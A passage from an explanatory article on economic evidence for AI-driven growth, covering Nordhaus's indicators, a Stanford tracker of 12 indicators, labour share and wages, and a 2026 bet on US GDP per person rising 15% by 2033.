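| Wages grow faster | No | Not tracked |

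Even the two signs Nordhaus found were weak. He extended the trend in capital's share and calculated that it would reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his model, in about 2100. He put the date for information technology's part of the capital stock more than a century away.

The Stanford researchers follow 12 indicators. They rate two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and see no decisive evidence overall. An indicator counts as strong if it is above 95% of the values they would expect from its history before 2020, and as mild if it is above 80% of them. If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, two or three of the 12 would exceed the 80% threshold by chance.

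Six is more than that, but the test measures each indicator against its 2010 level, so one that kept rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence. Both indicators rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, have been rising since long before generative AI. Two of those rated mild, computing equipment and electricity generation, would rise in any data-centre boom. Only the rating for real interest rates has changed since an earlier edition by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, from neutral to mild.

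Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) treats a falling labour share as the most reliable sign that AI agents are at work. This fits Hanson's model, in which machines take over labour's share of output. But labour's share has been falling in rich countries since the 1980s, so only a clearly faster fall would point to AI.

Capital per unit of output is harder to interpret. Nordhaus expected it to rise, since better machines mean more effective capital. The Stanford researchers dropped the test because the ratio could also fall once machines do nearly all the work, since each improvement would then let the same capital produce more output. Firms may also buy a lot of equipment before it replaces any workers, which would raise the ratio without changing the production function.

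Comparing wages with the cost of AI would be more revealing. In Hanson's model, wages fall with the price of computers once machine labour is profitable, so pay should start to fall with the price of AI in jobs that AI can do completely. This has not happened on any scale. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cites a 2026 study by Davis, which found that employment in the most exposed US industries had lagged since late 2022 but wages had not fallen. It also cites work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found fewer young workers in exposed occupations while pay there rose.

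### A bet on 15% growth

Forecasters can get a clear result by agreeing in advance on what would prove them wrong. In August 2026, Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against $60,000 from Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier.

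The bet's terms address several problems that make other forecasts hard to score. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession does not count. The result depends on official statistics, but AI systems do not count as people even if the government one day includes them in the population. The bet also needs no baseline, because it concerns total growth rather than the part AI caused.

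The threshold is so high that MacAskill's side would lose even if GDP grew 10% every year from 2027 to 2033, which would nearly double the economy. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, with GDP growth of 16.6% in its final year, would just pass the threshold.

The break-even chance of 20% divides the two sides' views and is not a forecast they share. Extra money is also worth less to people who have become much richer, so those betting on fast growth might accept these odds only if they thought its probability was well above 20%. This argument is weaker for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to charity.

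The economists in the survey would presumably have taken Moll's side. They gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance and, if it happened, growth above 7% in 2050 about a 10% chance, which puts the chance of both at about 1.4%. The comparison is loose because the bet requires only one exceptional year and ends much sooner. Unless a qualifying quarter comes first, the bet will be settled in early 2034, when the government publishes its first estimate for the end of 2033.
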